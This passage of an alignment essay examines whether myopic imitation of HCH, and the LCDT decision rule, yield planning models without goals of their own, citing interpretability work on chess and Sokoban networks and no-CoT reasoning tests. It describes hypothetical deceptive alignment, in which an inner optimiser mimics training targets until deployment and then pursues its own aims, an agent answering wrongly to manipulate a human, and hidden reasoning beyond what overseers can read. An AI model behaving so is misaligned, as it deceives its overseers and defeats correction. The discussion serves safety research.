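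The link from the training objective to the model's reasoning is weaker, because people may need a great deal of foresight to compute a target that a model can reach without any. Suppose every training question about the city happened to have the answer "The eastern levee". A tree of forecasters would have produced each target, but M could score perfectly by always giving that answer. A far-sighted objective leads to reasoning about the future only if the training questions are varied enough that shortcuts fail and the model is capable enough to learn something better.

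### dxu's dilemma

If M does take over the planning, it might also become dangerous. The commenter dxu put this to Hubinger as a dilemma about imitating any far-sighted and possibly unsafe process. Either the imitator ends up myopic and loses the part that made the process useful, or it imitates the whole process and is no safer than the original. In the second case, myopic training would have gained nothing. Hubinger's proposals reminded dxu of extra gears on a perpetual motion machine, which make the impossible step harder to find but don't remove it.

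The dilemma assumes that useful planning and deception have the same source. A planner looks for steps that would bring about a result, and misleading people is sometimes one of those steps. Separating the wanted strategies from the unwanted ones would take a filter that reflects human values in detail. On this view, building that filter would be as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, and a simple property like myopia couldn't separate them. dxu presented this argument as a guess at what Yudkowsky would say and neither endorsed nor rejected it.

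Hubinger proposes to build "just one single myopic optimizer". He was replying to TekhneMakre, who had pictured many myopic reasoners assembled into a far-sighted one. Hubinger said that the recursion is only in the objective, not in the model. HCH is an endless tree, but a model that imitates HCH need not contain a tree and can use any method that helps it find the answer closest to the one HCH would give.

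This is accurate for the finished model. During training, though, Amp(M) is an assembly of the kind TekhneMakre described, and M does work within it. What M learns about planning comes from that assembly, even if M later plans differently.

In his reply, Hubinger (evhub) also accepts that the model plans. When dxu asked how a myopic optimiser could deal with problems whose solutions reach far into the future, he answered that it "just reasons about them", using deduction, prediction and search like any other optimiser. This fits his concession to TekhneMakre about long-term reasoning, and it avoids the first half of the dilemma because the imitator keeps the useful planning.

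The distinction between myopic thought and myopic goals resolves an apparent disagreement between Hubinger and Wentworth, who summarised Yudkowsky's view in two claims. The first is that a pivotal act, meaning a single action big enough to secure the world against dangerous AI, probably requires working over long time horizons. The second is that a myopic solver can't solve a problem that requires this unless the problem is trivial. Hubinger accepted the first claim and rejected the second, but he rejects the second only for a solver that is myopic about what it is trying to achieve, and agrees with it for one whose thinking is myopic.

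On the second half of the dilemma, Hubinger conceded that a good imitator of a deceptive process would be deceptive. His solution was to choose a process that isn't deceptive. He thought HCH itself was probably not dangerous, though also probably not capable enough for the most ambitious tasks. HCH is far too inefficient to run directly, so a model is needed that gives the same answers with less computation.

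Cohen and Hutter argue for his side in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very bad imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. Replying to an argument they attribute to Yudkowsky, they grant that a goal-directed part of an imitator would have to understand the outside world, because the humans it predicts live there. But they dispute that it would come to see its own computations as a way to affect that world.

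But their argument is about imitating a human, and nobody has ever observed an endless tree of humans. Wentworth raised a similar difficulty in the comments. He thought an AI that imitates humans working on alignment should be about as safe as those humans, provided it copies them correctly and does the kind of work they would actually do. Replacing their ordinary work with HCH makes the second condition less likely to hold.

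After Hubinger's answer, dxu asked what myopia contributes if the safety already comes from the process being imitated. Steven Byrnes, without taking a side, suggested Hubinger might reply that HCH is only an idea, but engineers have to train a real network, which could introduce dangers the idea doesn't have. A network could plan thirty years of flood defence, as the people in HCH would, without planning around its own training.

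## How a network fits a search into a single pass

M is trained on the result of the planning in Amp(M), without the steps, and has to produce the same result in a single pass through its layers. It might memorise answers, learn rules of thumb that usually agree with the search, or carry out a shorter search inside the network. Chess is a good way to test which of these happens, because a chess program can search a position thoroughly and a network can be trained on the result alone.

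### Chess without a search

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, to score the legal moves in every position. Stockfish searched for up to 50 milliseconds per move to estimate the chance of winning after it. Producing all 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single machine about 24 years. The researchers then trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to predict each score from the position and the move, without showing it the lines of play that Stockfish had examined.

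To play a game, a short program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. A smaller network with 9 million parameters solved 88.9%. In games between programs, the largest network was still rated about 400 points below Stockfish, so it had learned much, but not all, of what the search could do.

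The network can't have done this by memorising positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues infer that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation can be distilled into a Transformer. But we can't tell from the network's strong play whether it looks ahead or just recognises promising patterns on the board. The network also had more to learn from than M would, because it saw a score for every legal move, about thirty per position.

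### Probes and interventions

One way to find out what a network computes on the way to its answer is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). If a probe can predict a move that the player will make two turns later, the activations contain information about that move. But the probe might be computing the move on its own, so researchers also train it on a network with random parameters, or on the raw input, and compare the results.

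A fact can be present in a network's activations without affecting its answer. To check, researchers change some activations and see whether the output changes. They may set an activation to zero (ablation) or replace it with its value from a different input (activation patching).

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied both kinds of test to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a network with a search. They switched off the search and studied only the network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. This is close to distillation because Leela's developers had trained the network on the output of searches guided by an earlier model. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square.

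In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should compute something about h4 before it moves the knight. The team collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and patched in activations from the altered one, one square at a time.

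Patching the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square of the immediate move, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the immediate move. Cutting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also blocked the connections that Leela seems to use to work out what a piece could do from its future square, which had an equally large effect in 60% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy,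 compared with 15% on a random network.

So a network trained on the results of a search can learn to look ahead. But the team chose hard puzzles with one best line, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The team also followed a single line of play, whereas a search compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested longer lines and alternative lines in the chess network Leela. A probe could read the seventh move, counting both players' turns, but only weakly, and this seems to be near the network's limit. In puzzles with two possible lines, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela switch to the other, which is some evidence that it compares lines.

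The look-ahead was also uneven. The player's fifth move mattered a lot when the opponent had captured a piece on each of the two previous turns, but hardly at all when the fifth move captured the piece that had just moved. A textbook search would treat both cases the same way, so Leela's version probably consists of several specialised mechanisms.

Even when look-ahead works, it may not determine the answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles it calls "forgotten", in which the model ends up giving the correct move little probability. It attributes these failures to learned priors (general expectations about good moves) that override the look-ahead. A model could therefore correctly forecast a levee's failure in its layers and still recommend the levee because that recommendation resembles earlier right answers.

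### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game and no search to copy. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

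The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions often traced connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

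They then edited the plans. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they changed the activations so that the network represented the long route. The player took the long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer edited. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. Edits of the same size in random directions worked in only 4% to 34%.

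This is better evidence of planning than the chess results, because the researchers could watch a plan form and then change the network's behaviour by rewriting the plan. But the network takes more than one pass to do this. It runs its three layers three times per move and keeps its internal state between moves, so a plan can develop over many passes. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether networks learn to plan in most environments.

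### The limit set by depth

A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of steps in a single pass.

In the street map example, the distances a network can find depend heavily on the method. If each layer of a 15-layer network could do the work of one round, the network could find distances up to 16 with the neighbour rule and up to 32,768 with the midpoint rule. However, the midpoint rule needs the distances between all pairs of junctions at every layer. In a town of 2,000 junctions, that means about 8 billion additions per layer, compared with the few thousand steps it takes to trace a single route. A network can make up for a lack of depth by doing more work in parallel, but only if the problem allows it and the network is wide enough.

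A network can also store results from training in its parameters. A model that has already learned the distances between the town's main junctions needs only a few steps to combine them. In iterated amplification, early rounds could supply such results for later ones.

Written reasoning removes the limit differently, by making each written word an input for another pass. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to measure how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind had introduced the idea earlier in 2026.

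Designers can increase this depth without adding parameters by sending activations through the same layers several times. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that such looped layers add hidden computation before each word, just as adding ordinary layers would. OpenAI used this design, also called recurrent depth, in its model GPT-6 Astra, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the model's use of it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, said the number of loops might be a "dial" that the company could easily turn up.

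### Preparing for later words

A language model makes a separate pass for each token (a word or part of a word). M makes a few passes to write "The eastern levee", but it must choose the levee by the time it writes "eastern". It could start choosing while it reads the question.

In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine compare two reasons why a model's activations might contain information about later words. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will be useful later. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the current word also happen to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained models so that errors on later words couldn't adjust the computation at earlier words. They call this myopic training too, although here it applies between the words of one text, not between questions. They found evidence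 for breadcrumbs in the small model GPT-2, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

Ordinary training of a language model rewards earlier computation for helping to predict later words. If engineers distil Amp(M) into a language model in the usual way, training rewards M for preparing the later words of the same answer, but not for making later questions easier.

Breadcrumbs also explain some successful probes. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with a simple probe that predicts words up to five tokens ahead. The probe relied more on features that training had shaped for predicting the next token than on features shaped for later ones. So a probe can read a future word from a model's activations even though the model did nothing to prepare for it.

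*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on text from an artificial grammar with models trained to find paths. The computation before a word was mostly informative about the next few words in the grammar models, but it stayed informative further ahead in the path-finding models, even those trained only to predict the next token. Preparation matters more in path-finding because a wrong first turn can make the destination unreachable.

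Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes by choosing a likely rhyming word before writing the line that leads to it. A grant report on Manifund, a site for funding research, objected that the evidence came from a single prompt. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method on many models. Adding a suitable vector to a model's activations could change which rhyme it wrote, for example to one ending in "-ight", or its answer to a question, such as "whale". A model has to write "a" before "whale" but "an" before "orca", so even a short answer can involve a little planning.

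Choosing a rhyme in advance takes much less work than solving a problem in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) looked for the final answer in a model's activations at the start of its written reasoning. It found a coarse signal, which it describes as "a pattern-matching gist" rather than a precise plan. On problems that combine several steps, a clear signal appeared only near the end of the reasoning.

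### How much a model can do without writing

Another way to measure hidden reasoning is to let a model write only the answer and see how hard a problem it can still solve. Researchers often express the result as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on competition mathematics. Without written reasoning, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

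*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a forum post from the same month, uses 37 sets of tasks ("CoT" is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and the tests contained too few long problems to show where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on each. This lowered the estimated time horizon from 150 minutes to about 19, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

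A commenter thought the assumption was unreasonable because Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The lower end of the range is safer than the upper end. The horizon for 80% success was only about one to two minutes, with or without the imaginary tasks.

Performance also varies widely between tasks, which a single horizon doesn't show. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 78% of chess puzzles and 77% of competition mathematics problems, but only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKens, which are number grids with arithmetic clues. People often solve such grids by trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it leads to a contradiction. This procedure is hard to fit into a limited number of layers.

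Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question. The added numbers give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, as the midpoint rule requires, but they contain no information about the problem and don't lengthen the chain of layers.

Subramani tested chains of facts more directly in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. One question requires identifying a city's airport, the inventor the airport is named after, and the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani lengthened the chain by describing the city, Belgrade, more and more indirectly.

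| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Both models answered without written reasoning. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. The study was informal, with 24 prompts and at least 20 attempts at each. But Subramani had made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. People who know the facts could answer the questions in under two minutes. A 30-minute horizon in mathematics therefore doesn't mean that Astra can do every kind of thinking that takes a person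 30 minutes without writing out its reasoning.

Subramani suspects that looped layers help because they give the network several chances to look up a fact and let it pass on more information than one written word can hold. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability. Either explanation could be right until someone tests the same model with and without loops.

### What M could learn from short targets

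The chess networks learned to generalise from brief verdicts because their training positions were too numerous and varied to memorise. M's training questions would need to be similarly varied, or M could answer them using rules of thumb.

Engineers sometimes train a language model to internalise its written reasoning by removing the steps from its training text a few at a time. Distillation removes them all at once, but M also trains on the subquestions, so it has fewer steps left to work out when it chooses between levees.

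More rounds can make the search behind each target much longer without adding layers to M. M can still match the targets if it stores useful results in its parameters or learns to do the work in parallel. Otherwise its imitation error will grow on questions that need long chains of dependent steps, such as a flood plan in which each council's decision depends on the outcome of the last. M may then give a plausible answer based on familiar cases. Leela's look-ahead fades at around the seventh move, while the searches that produced its targets could go deeper.

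None of these experiments shows that a network has a goal of its own. Leela's look-ahead would be as useful to a network that only predicts which move the earlier search would have chosen as to one that chooses moves in order to win. Bush and colleagues could redirect the Sokoban player along a longer route, but they counted an edit as successful only if the player still solved the level, so the successful edits changed its plan and not the outcome it was working towards. Finding flood forecasts inside M would leave the same uncertainty, because a myopic imitator of HCH would need them too.

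## Whether a model that can plan acquires goals of its own

Hubinger's plan needs a kind of model that forecasts thirty years of floods only to get its next answer right.

### An objective that stops at the answer

Hubinger imagines the model, M, as an optimiser, which searches through possible outputs for the one that scores best. The score depends only on how close the output itself is to the answer HCH would give. Hubinger describes the output as crossing a Cartesian boundary, a fixed line between the agent and the rest of the world. Only the text of M's answer crosses this boundary. He calls the boundary robust if the agent's concept of its own output stays the same whatever else it learns, for example that its answer is also a pattern of voltages in a data centre.

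Suppose M assigns probability 3/4 to HCH naming the eastern levee and 1/4 to HCH naming the northern one. M answers "The eastern levee" because that is more likely to match HCH's answer. The score doesn't depend on what the council does with the answer.

Hubinger expects such a model to have no motive to deceive. A deceiver says something false to influence what the listener believes or does, which this objective doesn't reward. A misleading answer would score well only if HCH would give it too. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources. M could imitate HCH better with more computers, but it would have to ask for them in place of answering a question. If the question were about levees, "Buy more computers" would be a poor match for HCH's answer, and better matches later don't count towards M's objective.

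In support, Hubinger cites a proof by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner about instrumental convergence, the tendency of many goals to favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. Turner found this tendency in goals about what the agent observes, but not in goals about its whole history of actions and observations.

For example, suppose a machine presses a red or a green button three times. If it presses red first, the screen freezes and later presses do nothing. If it presses green first, each later press changes the picture in a way that depends on the button. One sequence of pictures is therefore possible after red, and four are possible after green. If these five sequences are ranked at random, the top one follows green four times in five, so most goals about pictures are best met by keeping the screen working. The result changes if the ranking covers the button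 presses as well as the pictures. The machine can still make its last two presses in four different ways after the screen freezes, so there are four histories on each side, and the top-ranked history starts with green only half the time.

The result removes a general pressure towards power, but we can infer little from it about any one objective. An objective defined over actions can reward any sequence of actions, including one that seizes power. "Match HCH" is a single objective, so Hubinger's case depends less on this result than on the fact that M would have to give an answer that doesn't match HCH to gain anything else.

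Such an objective fits the kind of model Byrnes described, which plans as the people in HCH would, without taking its own training into account. HCH is not a trained network, so imitating it doesn't involve anticipating gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters) or the computers M runs on. On this reading, Hubinger uses "deception" in a narrow sense closely tied to a model's own training.

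Hubinger grants that an objective about outputs is not quite enough. The model might still change itself into a different sort of agent, or create other agents that plan ahead. It might also coordinate with similar agents elsewhere by reasoning that they will think the way it does. He and Adam Shimi designed a decision rule to show that at least one kind of agent avoids most of these problems.

### Cutting the links to other agents

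Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, start from causal decision theory, which chooses the action with the best causal consequences. It can use a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. LCDT, or lonely causal decision theory, alters the diagram before choosing:

1. The agent takes a causal diagram of its situation, with labels on every point where some agent makes a decision.
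2. It finds each path from its present decision to another agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own, and cuts the last arrow on that path.
3. It replaces each cut-off decision with a fixed estimate, which it calculates from a prior (an assumption held in advance) about what it will do itself.
4. It chooses the action with the best expected result in the altered diagram.

A shortened version of one of their test problems, adapted to the flood plan, shows the effect. M answers two questions. It scores 1 point for matching the human's answer on how often the harbour will flood, and 10 points for matching the human's choice between two levees. M can always match the first answer. If it does, the human chooses a levee by tossing a coin, and M has an even chance of matching the choice. If M gives a different first answer, the human gives up and copies M's choice of levee, so M is certain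 to match.

The important arrows are these:

- M's first answer → M's first score
- M's first answer → the human's choice of levee → M's second score

LCDT removes the arrow from M's first answer to the human's choice of levee, so that answer cannot change the expected second score, x.

| M's first answer | Expected total under causal decision theory | Expected total under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + x |
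| Wrong | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + x |

An agent using causal decision theory therefore deliberately gives a wrong answer, much like the model that returned a blank to make the human easier to predict, while an agent using LCDT gives the right answer. The prior affects x but not the choice.

When M only has to imitate HCH, the causal diagram has no arrow from M's answer to HCH's answer, so LCDT has nothing to cut and M still picks the most probable answer. LCDT and causal decision theory differ if M can also edit its own internal model of HCH. Under causal decision theory, M would rewrite the simulated people so that they always said the same thing, which would make them easy to predict. LCDT assigns no benefit to this edit, because it assumes that M's choices cannot change what the simulated people decide.

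Under this restriction, an LCDT agent can't usefully ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe the request will have any effect. The restriction also doesn't rule out all long-term plans. The agent might start building a factory for its later self to finish, if its prior gives a high probability that it will carry on and no other agent stands between the first step and the result.

LCDT also does not make an agent's goals good. Joe Collman pointed out in the comments that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its later self will act the same way whatever it does now. Hubinger replied that the agent would do this in training too, where engineers could see and correct it. LCDT is supposed to guarantee that an agent misbehaves after training only if it also misbehaves during training.

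Collman also questioned whether the altered diagram makes sense. Suppose an LCDT agent can burn a kite that someone is about to fly. It has to assume that burning the kite won't change what the person does next. It could then be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Hubinger accepted this, but argued that the contradiction arises only when the agent makes a decision, and that the agent learns about the world separately, with all the arrows in place. Shimi added that imitating HCH doesn't require changing anyone's options.

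Collman's most serious objection is that LCDT would make M misjudge which parts of the imitation it can safely shorten. To simulate a large tree of people with less compute, M has to choose which calculations to run in full and which to shorten. Some parts of the simulation will probably behave like agents, since they reproduce people. If M shortened a simulated engineer's storm calculation, the engineer's forecast would change, and perhaps HCH's final answer too, but LCDT would evaluate the shortcut as if the forecast stayed the same.

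Hubinger called this a real concern. He replied that M would try to simulate HCH without running any agents internally, which might be safer anyway, but acknowledged that this might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman doubted that the idea was coherent, because a simulation that gives the same output as an agent for every input seems to be an agent too. M could label each small part of the simulation as a non-agent, but it could also model a real person as a collection of cells and label each cell the same way. LCDT would then allow M to deceive that person. Shimi and Hubinger had already said that their guarantees no longer hold if the labels are wrong.

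Another commenter pointed out a problem that labels can't solve. Somebody could run a thousand copies of the agent and reward those that gave a particular answer. An agent that couldn't tell whether it was a copy might then give that answer too. The program handing out rewards could be too simple to count as an agent, so LCDT would have no arrow to cut.

By November 2021, Hubinger was calling LCDT a proof of concept and didn't expect the final solution to look much like it. LCDT does show that a rule for choosing actions can remove one motive for deception without making the agent ignorant of the future. But someone still has to find a training process that produces a model that follows such a rule.

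### Why training might produce something else

Distillation rewards M for matching the target, regardless of what M is trying to do. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals. M has to do long-term planning in any case, and planning requires a goal. For the flood question, the goal could be "fewer floods at a reasonable cost". Ngo thought M would learn such a goal much more naturally than the concept of imitating HCH.

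Hubinger answered that he had only described the model he wanted, not how to train it. He agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a proxy-aligned model, one whose goal fits the training data but isn't the goal the designers intended. The later steps of his plan were supposed to prevent this. Ngo skimmed them and still saw no reason why myopia would be more natural for a model to learn than "obey humans". Hubinger replied that people already know how to build weak myopic optimisers, whereas nobody knows how to build an optimiser of any ability that obeys humans. This shows that a short program can be myopic, but gradient descent might still find something else first.

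The training data can help distinguish imitation from shared goals, because HCH makes mistakes. Suppose its members consistently underestimate storm surges. An imitator would learn to repeat that mistake. A model that had the goal of reducing floods and understood storms better would choose a different levee from HCH, and distillation would penalise it each time it did so.

Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about human imitators in their paper on imitation learning (latest version in *AI Magazine*, November 2025). They were responding to David Krueger's argument that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the optimal version and pursue X by taking control of the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that human behaviour looks nothing like this, even when people try very hard, so an advanced predictor should notice the difference.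 They add that people can't generally recognise optimal actions, so it's unclear how anyone could collect a dataset of only those.

However, iterated amplification is meant to improve the dataset. As HCH's answers improve, there are fewer mistakes that could reveal whether M is imitating HCH or trying to prevent floods, which strengthens Ngo's objection. But the best answer to a question about levees is still the name of a levee, and improving such answers doesn't give M an example of seizing power to protect a city. The process Ngo describes therefore leads most directly to a model that shares HCH's aims and sometimes departs from HCH's answers to serve them.

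TekhneMakre had a broader worry. Hubinger had asked how a model with the goal of "imitating Evan" could end up deceiving anyone. TekhneMakre conceded that it plausibly wouldn't if it had no other goal, didn't pick one up by accident, and had a training process that wouldn't tip it into a "strategically malign state". But TekhneMakre considered such a model very unnatural, because to imitate a capable planner, M has to manage its own thinking strategically and reason about distant consequences, which TekhneMakre counted as already trying to do something besides imitating.

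TekhneMakre thinks a model that reasons this way is very close, in the space of possible algorithms, to one that does harmful strategic planning, so a small change could turn one into the other. Training discourages that change only to the extent that it would make M's answers to the training questions worse.

A planner that compares levees might need only a different ranking of outcomes to become dangerous. This is a reason to distrust good behaviour in training, but it doesn't show how likely such a change is. Most changes of this kind would also produce wrong answers about levees, so gradient descent would correct them, but it wouldn't correct a change that left every training answer the same.

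### Inner optimisers and deceptive alignment

An inner optimiser is a search process that training has produced inside a network, with an objective that may differ from the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this danger and calls such a process a mesa-optimiser. A planner inside M that ranks levees by how well they protect the city is not yet an inner optimiser with its own goal, since M may use it only to predict what HCH would recommend. It becomes one if M's outputs are chosen to promote the options the planner ranks highest.

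In deceptive alignment, the inner optimiser hides its objective until training ends. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitation learners. For M, the argument would be that distillation happens to produce an inner optimiser whose objective is to have as much concrete poured as possible. It infers that it is part of a network in training, and that any answer that differs from Amp(M)'s will lead gradient descent to change the network's parameters, including those that hold its objective. So it gives Amp(M)'s answers until the engineers deploy M and stop changing it, and then starts to recommend unnecessary levees.

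In training, this model and an honest imitator give the same answers and so get the same loss. Myopic training gives the inner optimiser no credit for what happens after deployment, but it also can't penalise the optimiser for caring about later events if that doesn't change its answers. For this to happen, the model must be able to plan, have an objective that extends beyond the next update, and know how training works. The 2019 paper argued only that such a model might emerge.

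Hubinger himself applied this worry to imitation. He discussed a plan to train a model to behave like Bob, a clever and trustworthy person, and then use many copies of it. If engineers knew only that the model behaved like Bob, he wrote, they had probably produced an inner optimiser whose objective "happens to correlate well with Bob's". He didn't consider such a model safe to amplify, and thought it was probably unsafe even to train. Hubinger therefore doesn't expect ordinary imitation training to produce a safe imitator, although he defends the claim that one could exist.

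### The case that imitators don't become schemers

Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic. They accept that an imitator may contain parts that plan, but they see several reasons why such a part might not control the imitator.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that a system may need to decide what to think about in order to predict people well. The part that makes these decisions has a goal, which is accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, so this part might try to gain that control. Others have replied to this argument.

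Cohen and Hutter ask what the part would believe about its own choices. It could believe that they affect only the rest of the current calculation, or that they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both beliefs fit everything the part has observed, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before the calculation ended. By Occam's razor, the part should prefer the simpler belief, that its choices affect only the calculation.

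Cohen and Hutter argue that the second belief requires more than the detailed model of the Earth, including its computers, that a good predictor of human affairs already has. To choose between options, the part has to work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make, and a model of the Earth as it is doesn't contain those choices. Somebody, or some training process, would have to add a rule for how each hypothetical choice would alter one particular machine, and no observation has ever required such a rule.

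They also consider whether the part might discover by accident that unusual calculations can affect the outside world through the hardware. Engineers design computers to prevent this, and a part that believes its choices have no effect outside the computer has no reason to look for such calculations.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but say that a planning routine has to be given a goal, the available actions and their consequences. It might work out which emails and payments would get a computer factory built, but the result is a list stored in memory, and the factory won't be built unless something acts on that list. To be dangerous by itself, the routine would have to treat writing to that memory as its action and plan what to write based on its effects on the world. Imitating a person who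 plans a factory doesn't require this.

Cohen and Hutter first object that deceptive alignment requires beliefs an imitator doesn't need. People assume that the world will still be there tomorrow because their survival has depended on that assumption. But a part of an imitator survives training because it helps with the current prediction, so it doesn't need to represent a world in which it continues past the next update. It also doesn't need a view about what "it" is. Existing planning programs work without one, and the data can't determine whether "it" means a calculation, a network or a series of networks. Cohen and Hutter conclude that Hubinger and colleagues assume a more complicated inner optimiser than they acknowledge.

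Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that the inner optimiser couldn't protect itself. A deceptive network needs some part that works out the right answer, which they call the subimitator. During training, the inner optimiser only has to let the subimitator's answer through, and they point out that something inert could do this as well. Gradient descent should therefore replace the inner optimiser with something simpler, or use its parameters to improve predictions. The inner optimiser can't prevent this, because it can only let the answer through or block it, and neither choice lets it steer changes to a huge number of parameters.

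Cohen and Hutter don't regard this argument as conclusive. It depends on the network's design, and they say that reusing parameters across a network, as networks with looped layers do, complicates it because the subimitator and the inner optimiser could then share parameters. Cohen and Hutter still expect the same pressure to apply. If engineers train a network to recognise both pictures and music and then stop showing it music, it gets worse at recognising music as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. An inner optimiser whose decision is always "yes" should fade in the same way.

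They also don't think the 2019 paper's examples show anything about a system that learns to predict people, because those examples involve reinforcement learning without a model of the world, where a system learns directly from rewards. Hubinger told them that he thinks the paper's argument applies to every kind of machine learning.

### When the target is HCH

Some of Cohen and Hutter's arguments about imitating a human are weaker when the target is HCH, or the Amp(M) that stands in for it during training.

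They started from the premise that no human has ever taken control of humanity, but this may show only that nobody has been able to. HCH is supposed to be far more capable than any human, and there is no historical record of what people would do with that much ability.

The reply about planning routines has a similar weakness. Cohen and Hutter say that humans plan in a competent but slightly lazy way, so an imitator has little use for a planner that pursues a goal by every available means. But HCH is designed to plan far more thoroughly than one person can, so M needs an equally thorough planner. Their point about the routine's inputs still holds, because a planner used to work out which levee HCH would choose need not consider how M's own calculations affect the world. However, M's output is advice that the city may follow. If HCH would recommend a harmful plan, M could recommend it too,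 even without an inner optimiser.

Amplification also weakens the claim that M never observes outputs like its own having an effect. A model that imitated one person from old records would see only what the person did, whereas in amplification each target depends on what the previous model told the human. To predict the targets well, M may have to learn how such answers change the human's conclusion, for example that a blank answer makes the human fall back on guesswork. This is part of the connection between a model's answers and the outside world, which Cohen and Hutter consider too complicated to arise without a reason. M would still have to identify itself with the earlier model. It would also have to care about effects that come after its own answer, and the loss doesn't reward that. Their argument therefore still holds in a weaker form, mostly because training is myopic.

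Cohen and Hutter's argument about gradient descent is harder to assess for HCH. It is strongest when the subimitator does everything useful and the inner optimiser merely approves the result. But M can't copy HCH exactly, and on a hard question its best method may be to actually plan how to reduce floods and report the outcome. The planner is then doing useful work, and gradient descent would preserve it. Only the extra step of checking whether training is over should fade. Whether it fades before deployment depends on how much of the network's capacity it uses, which Cohen and Hutter don't estimate.

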